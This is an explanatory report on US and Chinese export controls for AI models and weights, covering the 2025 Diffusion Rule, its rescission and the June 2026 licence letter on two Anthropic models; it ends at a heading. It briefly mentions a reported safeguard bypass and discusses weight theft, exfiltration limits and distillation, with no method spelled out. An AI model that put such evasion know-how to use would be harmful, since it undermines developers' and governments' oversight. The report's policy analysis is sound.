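# International controls on transfers of advanced AI systems and model weights

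## What is being controlled, and when does AI count as exported?

Export controls are laws that require a company to get its government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. They cover weapons and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as encryption software and advanced computer chips. Since 2025 the United States and China have both moved to add advanced AI models. The United States put the weights of some models on its control list in January 2025. In June 2026 it told Anthropic to get licences before letting any foreigner use two of its models, and in November 2026 it took model weights off the list. China's rules are still in draft.

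Some of these measures apply to a file and others to the use of a service, and much of the legal dispute comes from this difference.

### Weights and chips

An AI model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on whatever a user enters. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, describes how developers make one in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule that first added model weights to the US export control list. Developers design the operations and write them into code, but at that stage the program's output is largely meaningless. They then train the program by feeding it large quantities of data while an algorithm scores the output and adjusts the weights, the many numbers that set how heavily the result of each operation counts.

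Model weights are the expensive part of an AI system to reproduce. Developers often publish their designs and supporting code, and a competitor can reverse-engineer much of what they keep private, but producing new weights takes a new training run on a large cluster of advanced chips.

Chips are easier to control than model weights. A factory makes the chip, a carrier moves it, a customs officer can inspect it, and a buyer who wants another has to go back to a seller. Copying a weight file costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). At one byte per parameter, the file is about 2.8 terabytes and fits on a portable hard drive. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that export controls on hardware have worked reasonably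 well where the object is material and traceable. A weight file is barely material and hard to trace. But running a model the size of Kimi K3 takes many advanced chips working together, so a thief or buyer without them gains little from the file.

### Holding the weights and using the model

Most people who use a leading model never receive its weights. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send requests and get answers over the internet, often through an API, a connection that lets one program call on another. This is called remote access.

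The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes levels of access between a fully closed model and a fully open one. A customer may have API access only, or may also be able to fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular purpose) on the developer's servers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. A fully open model also includes its training code and data. People often call open-weight models "open source", but most of their developers don't release the training code and data.

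*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, cut off abusive customers, update the safeguards and withdraw the model altogether. The developer loses all these powers over a downloaded copy. The new holder can strip out the safety training, compress the model to run on cheaper hardware, connect it to other software and pass it on, and the developer may never find out. A government can therefore order a company to end remote access immediately, but no order can recover a copy that has already been downloaded.

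The question matters most in the United States and China. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, call these two the "producer states" and describe all other countries as dependent to varying degrees. The two countries control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The National Law Review, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that American organisations produced 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese ones 35, while no other country produced more than eight. The leading American models are closed and customers use them through APIs, while anyone can download the leading Chinese ones. A control on moving closed weights therefore mainly affects American companies, and a control on publishing weights would mainly affect Chinese ones.

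Export controls on chips, which the United States has tightened since October 2022, restrict access to the hardware used to make models. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the newest of these controls, which extends to renting out computing power in data centres abroad. Controls on models, the subject from here on, restrict transfers of the finished product.

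### The routes abroad

A foreign company, government or individual can get at a model's capability in at least eight ways.

| Route | What the foreign party gets | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading open weights | The whole model, permanently | The developer or its government before release; in practice nobody afterwards |
| Deployment on a server abroad | A copy on foreign soil, which the developer may still operate | The developer; its government, through a licence |
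| Remote access | Answers, for as long as the account stays open | The developer at any moment; its government, if its law extends to services |
| Licence or sale of the technology | Weights, code or know-how, under a contract | The developer; the licensing authority |
| Purchase of the company | Everything the company owns, and usually its staff | The shareholders; a government that screens foreign investment |
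| Staff who move | Methods and experience, seldom the file | The employer, in part, by contract; a government, for technology it controls |
| Theft | The whole model, perhaps without the developer's knowledge | The developer's security staff; counter-intelligence services |
| Training another model on the outputs | An imitation of some of the model's skills | The developer, if it notices the pattern of requests |

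Developers often choose to deploy their models abroad. In its 2025 rule, BIS accepted that American companies might have to store models at foreign facilities to serve foreign customers well. The stored copy is then under another state's jurisdiction and within reach of the facility's operator, even if the developer never intends to hand it over.

Training a model on another model's outputs is usually called distillation. A developer sends a very large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The developer's model gains some of the stronger model's skill without any transfer of weights. Anyone with an account can try this, and each request may look like ordinary use.

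A researcher who changes jobs cannot have memorised a model's trillions of weights, but may well remember how the team produced them, which training methods failed, and what to try next. Woodward and Rogoyski think that controls can become largely ineffective over time as experts move to where the pay and the computers are best.

Export law is least suited to covering the purchase of an AI company. American regulations treat a change of ownership as an export only for spacecraft. A foreign buyer could therefore acquire an AI developer without exporting anything, so long as the weights stayed where they were and no foreign person gained access to them. Governments that worry about such purchases mostly rely on investment screening, a separate body of law.

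### How export control works

Most export-control systems have the same main parts, though the details differ by country. The American system is the best documented. Its legal authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which BIS implements through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, in the version current in August 2026, the rules cover nearly everything in the United States and items of American origin wherever they are. They also cover foreign products with enough controlled American content, in most cases more than 25 per cent by value, and some foreign products made with specified American technology. Whether a covered item needs a licence depends first on the Commerce Control List, which describes items in technical terms and gives each entry a code. The code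 for closed model weights was 4E091. An exporter checks the entry against the destination to see whether a licence is required. Covered items that are not on the list are labelled EAR99, and most of them can be exported without a licence.

Where a licence is necessary, the government's review policy matters as much as the requirement. Under a "presumption of denial", applications normally fail. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau, which did not require changing the list of controlled items. Licence exceptions also allow a whole class of transfers to go ahead without an application. In 2014, for example, one exception allowed companies to send certain encryption software to non-government users in all but five countries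 to set up a cloud-based shop.

End-use controls depend on who will use an item and for what, and they can apply to items that are not on any control list. Some also cover services. When a company asked about cloud computing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) answered that selling computing capacity was not an export, but that a provider would still need a licence if it knew its service would directly assist the making of chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or of missiles in certain countries. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider cannot avoid the requirement by ignoring strong evidence.

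BIS can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that particular transfers now need a licence. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation, and may never be made public. In April 2025 BIS used one to stop Nvidia, the American chip designer, from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. The National Law Review notes that the only public record was a filing Nvidia made to investors. One ground for such letters is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The government cited that ground in its June 2026 letter on Anthropic's models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

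US export controls continue to apply after an American item leaves the country. Sending the item from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and changing its user or use within one foreign country is an in-country transfer. Either may need its own licence, even if the original shipment had one.

An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. If an American company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in California, the law treats the disclosure as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A look at a screen or a conversation may be enough. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* explains that the rule exists because working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information. Citizens, green-card holders and people with certain kinds of protected status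 are exempt.

Unclassified technology or software counts as published, and is no longer subject to the EAR, once its owner makes it available to the public without restricting further distribution, for example by posting it on an open website. A file that goes only to customers who promise not to share it does not qualify. Results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish are also excluded, unless the researchers accept secrecy for commercial or national-security reasons.

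### One model, four routes

Larch is an invented model that an American company has trained and keeps on its own servers. The American control list currently has no entry written for its weights, because BIS removed entry 4E091 effective 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This example assumes that such an entry is back in force, covers only closed weights, and requires a licence for every foreign country.

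**A server in Norway.** The company wants to serve European customers from a rented data centre. Sending encrypted weights there is not yet an export, provided that the encryption meets the official standard, nobody else has the key, and the company does not deliberately store the file in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. But this exemption covers only sending and storing. To answer questions, Larch has to run, which on ordinary hardware means decrypting the weights on the Norwegian server. On the most natural reading, the company then needs a licence. It needs a new authorisation if it copies the weights on to Brazil (a re-export) or lets a second Norwegian firm take over the copy (an in-country transfer). Export law was designed for this kind of transfer, and the regulations have a name for every step. But the transfer is hard to detect. No customs officer will see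 the file leave, so the government depends on the company or an informer to report it.

Suppose the company hires an Indian citizen on a work visa as an engineer in California and gives her access to Larch's weights. That is a deemed export to India, and the company needs a licence even though the weights have not left the country. Giving her the password also counts if the company knows this will let her access the file without the required permission. The company would not need a licence if she had a green card. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that a control on weights may lock out some of the researchers who could fix the problem that worries the government.

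If she later goes home and joins a competitor, it is less clear how the controls apply. Describing controlled technology to her new colleagues would be a release, but the entry in this example covers weights, not what she knows about training the next model.

**A customer in another country.** A foreign firm opens an account and sends Larch its questions through the API. On the traditional American view, Larch has not exported any software. The *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), covers this arrangement: the foreign user sends data to an American server, which processes it and returns the results, so the program stays on the server. Under a 2009 opinion, the provider of computing capacity did not have to ask a customer's nationality. Mayer Brown counts three such opinions, all still on the BIS website when Commerce took the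 opposite position in its June 2026 letter. Congress had been considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. The bill had not passed by mid-November 2026.

Under the 2014 opinion, "technology" might be exported in such a case even though software was not. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, develops this point. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so if Larch wrote out instructions for building a controlled cyber-weapon, the answer itself could be an export. Only some answers would meet that definition. If the customer distilled Larch by asking it a million questions about school mathematics and ordinary programming, probably no single answer would be controlled technology, and the weights would never move. A traditional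 export law would not apply, and the company's terms of service and account monitoring would be the only barrier.

**A public download.** The company posts Larch's weights on an open website. Because the weights are now published, they are no longer subject to the EAR. The list entry doesn't cover them either, because it applies only to closed-weight models. The weights can now go to any country without a licence, including to the data centre in Norway that previously required one. A military laboratory can download the file, fine-tune it and send it on to a third country without breaking the rules on re-export and in-country transfer, which cover only items subject to the EAR.

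A government could close this gap. American regulations already control two kinds of published material: some encryption software, and files that a computer-controlled machine can use to make a gun.

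## How did the United States first put model weights under export control?

The United States began considering export controls on AI several years before it controlled a model. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required the government to keep identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" that mattered to national security but were not yet on the control list. In November 2018, BIS asked the public which technologies to add and suggested AI as one category. The first AI control to follow, in January 2020, covered a narrow class of programs that automate the analysis of satellite and aerial images.

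By 2024 some members of Congress doubted that the 2018 act gave BIS clear power over AI models. The ENFORCE Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2024, would have named AI systems in the statute and let BIS require licences for them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by a wide margin, but the full House never voted on it.

BIS went ahead anyway, relying on the act's general powers to regulate exports and keep a control list. It published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. It was an interim final rule, which has legal force before the public has commented. Exporters had until 15 May to comply.

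The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the rule mainly by pointing to the damage a single leak could do. Intelligence agencies had warned that advanced models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. A terrorist group that obtained a model's weights might permanently have all of the model's abilities. Chinese companies had reportedly used subsidiaries in other countries to buy restricted chips, and BIS thought weights would be even easier to divert, since anyone who stole them could instantly send copies anywhere. The rule therefore tightened controls on chips, which are needed to train a model, and added a control on the weights that training produces.

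### What entry 4E091 covered

The new entry, 4E091, covered the "parameters" of closed-weight models trained with 10^26 or more operations. Parameters meant any value a model learns in training, which includes more than weights in the strict sense. The count of operations included fine-tuning but not collecting and preparing the training data. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip at the time, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so ten thousand of them would need almost four months at full speed to reach the threshold.

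BIS used training compute as a proxy for a model's capability. Researchers broadly agreed that, for a given model design, more compute produces a better model. Developers also set a compute budget before training, so they would know in advance whether the rule applied to them. BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations because models trained with less compute were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered equivalents. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had used the same threshold for requiring developers to report to the government. BIS said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

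Two notes narrowed the entry. Note 1 excluded any model whose weights had been published, along with versions trained further using up to 2 × 10^25 additional operations or 25 per cent of a reference figure, whichever was higher. Without this allowance for further training, a company that privately adapted an open model could have ended up holding a controlled item.

Note 2 defined the reference figure as the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. The entry did not cover closed models trained with fewer operations than that, because BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal one when a better model was free to download. The effective threshold was therefore 10^26 operations or the reference figure, whichever was higher.

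Note 2 was harder to apply than it looked because the number of operations "needed" to reach a given ability depended on who trained the model. BIS observed that closed developers had private techniques for getting more ability from the same amount of computation. It described the exclusion as covering models weaker than the best open model, but the test in the note was the number of training operations. A very efficient closed model could therefore be excluded despite being stronger than the best open one, and an inefficient one could remain controlled despite being weaker. Exporters could classify their own models or ask BIS for a ruling. The US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy were to supply technical opinions.

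The entry also covered models trained abroad. BIS extended its "foreign direct product" rules, which bring some foreign goods under American law, to model weights. A model above the threshold was subject to American law if a foreign data centre had trained it on advanced chips that were themselves subject to American law. Training at this scale requires advanced chips, and BIS had found that many foreign developers were using ones made with American technology, so few large foreign models would have fallen outside the rules. Fine-tuning a model afterwards on other hardware did not remove it from control.

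### Two invented models

If matching the best open-weight model at the time takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations, the allowance for further training is a quarter of that, 4 × 10^25, because this is more than the fixed allowance of 2 × 10^25.

Rowan is a closed model from Texas. Its developer used 1.2 × 10^26 operations in the main training run and another 10^25 in fine-tuning, for a total of 1.3 × 10^26. That is above the basic threshold but below the reference figure, so Note 2 excludes Rowan from the entry and the company needs no licence under it for any country. Sanctions and end-use controls still apply. In January 2025, Rowan would have needed a licence because BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Rowan's legal status changed only because another company published an open-weight model.

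Hazel belongs to a French company, which made it by downloading the open model and training it further on Nvidia chips in Lyon. For simplicity, assume the open model took 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train. The company used another 6 × 10^25 and has kept the new weights private. The extra training exceeds the allowance of 4 × 10^25, so Note 1 does not exempt Hazel. The total, 2.2 × 10^26, exceeds the reference figure, so Note 2 does not exempt it either. Hazel is therefore controlled, and because the chips were subject to American law, the company needs American permission or a licence exception to send the weights abroad. It would have needed neither if it had stopped at 3 × 10^25 extra operations or published the result.

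### Who could receive the weights

The rule formally required a licence to send controlled weights to any country, but in practice the outcome depended on where the recipient was headquartered. The rule sorted countries into three groups and used the same groups for chips.

| Recipient's headquarters | Advanced chips | Controlled weights |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 listed partners, among them Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No licence if the buyer certified how it would use them | No licence, with security conditions for storage outside the group |
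| Most other countries, among them India, Poland, Israel, Brazil and Singapore | Licences normally granted up to a national cap; more for approved data-centre companies | Licence normally refused |
| Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, among them China, Russia and Iran | Licence normally refused | Licence normally refused |

Each country's cap for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million total processing performance (TPP). TPP is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. A government that gave the United States security assurances could have its cap doubled. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, did not count against the cap.

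There was no quota for weights. The only available licence exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization, let companies from the listed countries receive controlled weights at home and store them in most other countries. Under this exception, an American developer could run its model in its own data centre in Warsaw but could not give a copy to a Polish bank. The rule also waived the deemed-export requirement for permanent regular employees of companies from the listed countries, so the Indian engineer in the Larch example would have needed no licence if she was on the company's permanent staff.

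The rule set detailed security conditions for storing model weights outside the listed countries, according to the regulatory text reproduced in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. The data centre had to meet the security standard that American agencies require of cloud services for their most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. Server areas could not have windows. The operator needed a plan to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, and either guards patrolling around the clock or an alarm system with a fifteen-minute response. Nobody who had worked for the government, army or intelligence services of an embargoed country could enter unescorted.

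Other conditions dealt with theft over the network. The weights had to be kept on machines that no other organisation used. The operator had to work out the data rate each connection to the weights needed to function properly and cap it at that rate. If that rate was high enough to extract the weights within six months, the connection had to be a narrow, reviewed interface that allowed only defined tasks such as answering questions. Extracting a file the size of Kimi K3's, about 2.8 terabytes, in six months would take about 180 kilobytes a second, which is slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

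BIS also told cloud providers to treat a job as a warning sign if it involved training a controlled model for a customer based outside the listed countries, and to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. Buyers of chips under the exception had to promise not to rent them out for such training.

The rule placed no new restriction on using a model through an API. BIS wanted foreigners to keep access to American models while the weights stayed in secure buildings, and it thought a staged release would give the government time to understand each generation of models before the weights spread. The rule did not settle whether older law already covered remote access, which became an urgent question in June 2026.

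### Why open weights stayed out

As usual, BIS left published information outside the regulations, and it specified in its security conditions that none of them prevented "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

Because the rule excluded open models, a developer could have published weights for anyone to download that it probably could not have sold to a hospital in Brazil. The exclusion makes sense only if open models are weaker than closed ones or do enough good to outweigh the danger, and BIS argued both. It judged that the most advanced open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because developers had trained them with less computation. It also said that open models benefited small research groups working on safety and on defences against cyberattacks, small companies such as the makers of translation applications, and governments that wanted to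 test a model's risks for themselves. The main parties able to exploit a closed model's weights, it said, were the developer, those who had negotiated with the developer, and thieves.

This reflected BIS's judgement that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now". The judgement drew on a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department office that advises the president on telecommunications. NTIA had recommended that the government monitor open-weight models instead of restricting them. Officials were to collect evidence on risks and benefits, including the gap in ability between open and closed models, and the government would reconsider if the evidence crossed a threshold set in advance.

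BIS did not argue that it lacked the power to control published weights. Many American lawyers think the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, would be an obstacle to such controls, and they cite two 1990s cases about encryption software.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining it. The government told him he needed a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court panel ruled for him by two votes to one. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, and that letting officials refuse publication licences at their discretion was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning censorship before publication. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. The government loosened its encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place,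 so the ruling never became binding law.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for his course on computers and the law. In 2000 another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, because it is a means of exchanging ideas about programming. The court sent the case back to the trial judge to consider under the new rules.

Applied to AI, the argument is that weights also convey information, since researchers study them, compare them and build on them. Requiring a licence before posting them would then be the kind of advance permission that the Bernstein panel condemned.

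The opposing argument is based on what a weight file does. The control list has long included a note that encryption software is controlled "because of its functional capacity", and not for any informational value. The court in Junger's case accepted that function matters. In its view, code is both speech and a working tool, and the government may regulate the tool if doing so serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more speech than necessary. In 2001 a third appeals court used similar reasoning to uphold an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. Weights also look less like speech than source code does, because nobody writes the individual numbers in a weight file or can read them as an argument. The Bernstein panel dealt with code that people write and read, and expressly left aside machine-readable code.

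The opposing argument is probably the stronger of the two for a narrow control on models with proven dangerous abilities, but not for a broad licensing scheme with no clear standards or deadlines. Neither argument mattered much for 4E091, because refusing a licence to sell a secret file to one foreign customer is ordinary export control. BIS also did not restrict publication, so it avoided the question a court would have found hardest.

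### Objections and defence

Most of the complaints were about chips. National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) reports that many American technology companies had warned before the rule was published that it would disrupt and harm their business. Nvidia called it misguided and said it would hold back innovation worldwide. Oracle, which runs data centres in many countries, argued that it would hand foreign customers to Chinese suppliers. Microsoft accepted the security conditions but asked the government to abolish the middle group, because customers there could not be sure of getting enough American chips and would look elsewhere.

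The middle group included many countries friendly to the United States. Ten of the European Union's 27 member states were on the favoured list, although all 27 belong to a single market. A company headquartered in Poland could not use the exception even for a data centre in France. The European Commission objected the day the rule came out, saying it was in America's own interest for the whole union to buy advanced chips without limits. Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore also faced caps.

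The rule's defenders answered that chips sold to loosely supervised countries would otherwise end up serving China, and that the caps gave the U.S. government a way to win security commitments. They also said the caps would affect few buyers, because ordinary orders were well below them. Anthropic publicly backed the rule in April 2025 and asked for some limits to be tighter. The law firm Gibson Dunn told clients in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) that the concerns behind the rule would also motivate officials in the incoming Trump administration.

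The control on weights caused less trouble, mainly because it stopped few existing transactions. Leading American companies sold access to their models but rarely sold the weights themselves, and the exception covered their own data centres in most countries. The control mattered more as a precedent and a set of security standards than as a limit on trade. BIS never enforced it, so there is no evidence of how it would have worked.

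### Twenty-two months on the books

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and export risks, reports that BIS also said the rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status".

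BIS could not repeal the rule by announcement, and the rule, including 4E091, remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, BIS said that a notice of rescission would follow and a replacement would come "in the future". In the meantime Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials to ignore the rule. Some accounts treat this as the end of the rule, including the law firm Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, although its text describes an instruction not to enforce.

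The delay had legal consequences. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, to decide whether the May press release was itself a rule. Her question arose under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Meanwhile, companies had to judge how much risk to take with a regulation that was formally in force.

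BIS drafted a replacement and sent it to the White House for review as a final rule on 26 February 2026, but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The draft would have rescinded parts of the Diffusion Rule and provided a "more streamlined framework" for American AI technology abroad.

In June 2026 the unenforced Diffusion Rule caused confusion about an older requirement. Since 2023 exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to a data centre in another country. The Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to a different section of the regulations, and Holland & Knight (2026) explains that companies began to ask whether BIS had suspended it along with the new requirements. BIS answered that it had not. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms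 Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule did not cover this requirement because it was older than the rule. Country Group D:5 is the regulations' label for countries under an American arms embargo.

### What replaced it

The interim final rule of 19 November 2026 formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and created no new entry for weights. The new controls apply to chips and the computers that contain them, and depend on who will use the computing power. BIS is taking comments until 18 January 2027, so the details may change.

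Under the main test described in The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows, or has reason to know, that advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP in total. BIS considers each application on its merits. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Those chips would need more than four years at full speed to perform 10^26 operations, so the limit is far below what a developer needs to train a frontier model.

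For example, a data centre in Portugal that rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company provides 7.9 million TPP, which is under the limit. If the operator rents the company another 400 at a second site, and the two sites work as a single pool, the total is 14.2 million and the chips need a licence. Splitting the rental between two Chinese customers would not remove the licence requirement, because the test counts everything a data centre provides to such companies.

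The licence requirement still applies after the chips are sold. An operator that bought its hardware for European customers needs a licence if it later begins to rent large amounts to Chinese ones, because the regulations treat the change as an in-country transfer. Operators that were already over the limit on 19 November have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one. BIS expects exporters to obtain a data centre's records on who its customers are and who owns them. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter can clear up the doubt. Systems that only recommend products or content to users, such as those that online shops run, are exempt if they do not generate text, images or software.

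The rule also names five countries (Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand) where BIS sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted to China. Most advanced chips going there now need a licence, but companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. BIS may add more countries. The list is much shorter than the Diffusion Rule's, which covered most of the world, and it doesn't set national caps as that rule did.

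The November rule can still affect the use of models. It counts computing power provided "for" Chinese companies as well as to them, and BIS has explained that this covers a customer from another country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies it with models. If a Singaporean developer rents 1,000 H100s in Portugal and uses them to answer questions from a bank in Beijing, the chips may need a licence, even though no weights have gone to China and the bank has no direct access to the chips. The Diffusion Rule, by contrast, let approved data centres provide API access and rent out chips for running models, and BIS had said it would restrict this only if it placed the same limits on computers in the United States.

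## What happened when Washington restricted two named models in June 2026?

For eighteen days in June 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, needed a licence before it could let any foreigner use its two newest models. The Commerce Department imposed this requirement by letter while its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was still declining to enforce its own 2025 control on model weights. The letter went much further than the 2025 rule, covering even people who only typed questions into a model and read the answers.

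### From voluntary cooperation to a shutdown

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between AI developers and the government and disclaimed any licensing scheme. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes a thirty-day review of a new model's cyber abilities before release, under a framework due by 1 August.

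A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. A person close to the company told Reuters reporter Freifeld that the government had worked with Anthropic on testing Fable 5 and had approved its release.

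The government then learned of a reported way to bypass the models' safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model in-country, whatever the destination, and to give any foreign national access, even an Anthropic employee in California. Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. The department threatened Anthropic with prosecution if it did not comply, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

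American customers could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for every customer worldwide. Its older models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), published the same day, the company said it would comply but objected to the method. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In its view, this order met none of those conditions.

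Talks began at once, and Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had tested other developers' models against the same standard, what would persuade it to lift the requirement, and whether any other company would get a similar letter from Commerce.

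### The exemption and the withdrawal

In a second letter, sent on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were now in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The letter exempted those partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* notes that Lutnick did not mention Fable 5, the weaker and more widely used of the two models. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that he also reserved the right to change the scope of the requirement if circumstances changed.

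Commerce withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

| From | Licence requirement | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | None | Selected Glasswing partners | The public |
| 12 June | Both models, for every foreign person | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | As before, except for trusted partners and Anthropic's staff using Mythos 5 | Approved American organisations | No customers |
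| 1 July | None | Approved American organisations | The public worldwide |

The last row shows that access to Mythos 5 did not return to what it had been. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to offer the model to a foreign partner. But according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had restored access only for the American organisations the government had approved, and was still coordinating with officials about the other Glasswing partners at home and abroad. The government thus still had a say in which foreigners could use the model after its legal order had ended.

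Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but stops harmless programming requests more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, examined the safeguards before and after the change.

Anthropic published four commitments to the government alongside the news. First, when a new model materially advances abilities that matter to national security, the company will give designated agencies early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to work with the government's testers. Second, it will quickly notify officials about serious ways around its safeguards and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports with them before publication. Third, it will set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and supply computing capacity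 for official tests. Fourth, it will work with the government and its competitors on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Some of these commitments continued work Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years. The commitments set no dates or penalties, and the agencies made no promises in return about how they would treat the next model. Lutnick nevertheless cited Anthropic's cooperation when he eased the controls, writing in his 26 June letter that the company had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). After the withdrawal, he wrote on X that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

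On the same day as the second letter, OpenAI announced it was limiting the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. The law firm Steptoe says the first group to get access was about 20 organisations approved by the White House, with no public list and no way to apply. OpenAI called this a short-term step and said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default".

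Commerce had ordered Anthropic to get a licence, but it only asked OpenAI to wait. The legal position of GPT-5.6 was therefore different, although Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the administration "extended the restrictions" to it. OpenAI had good reason to agree, because it had seen Commerce shut down a competitor's best products two weeks earlier. But a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge in court, and officials who make a request do not have to say which law allows it.

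### The legal case for the letter

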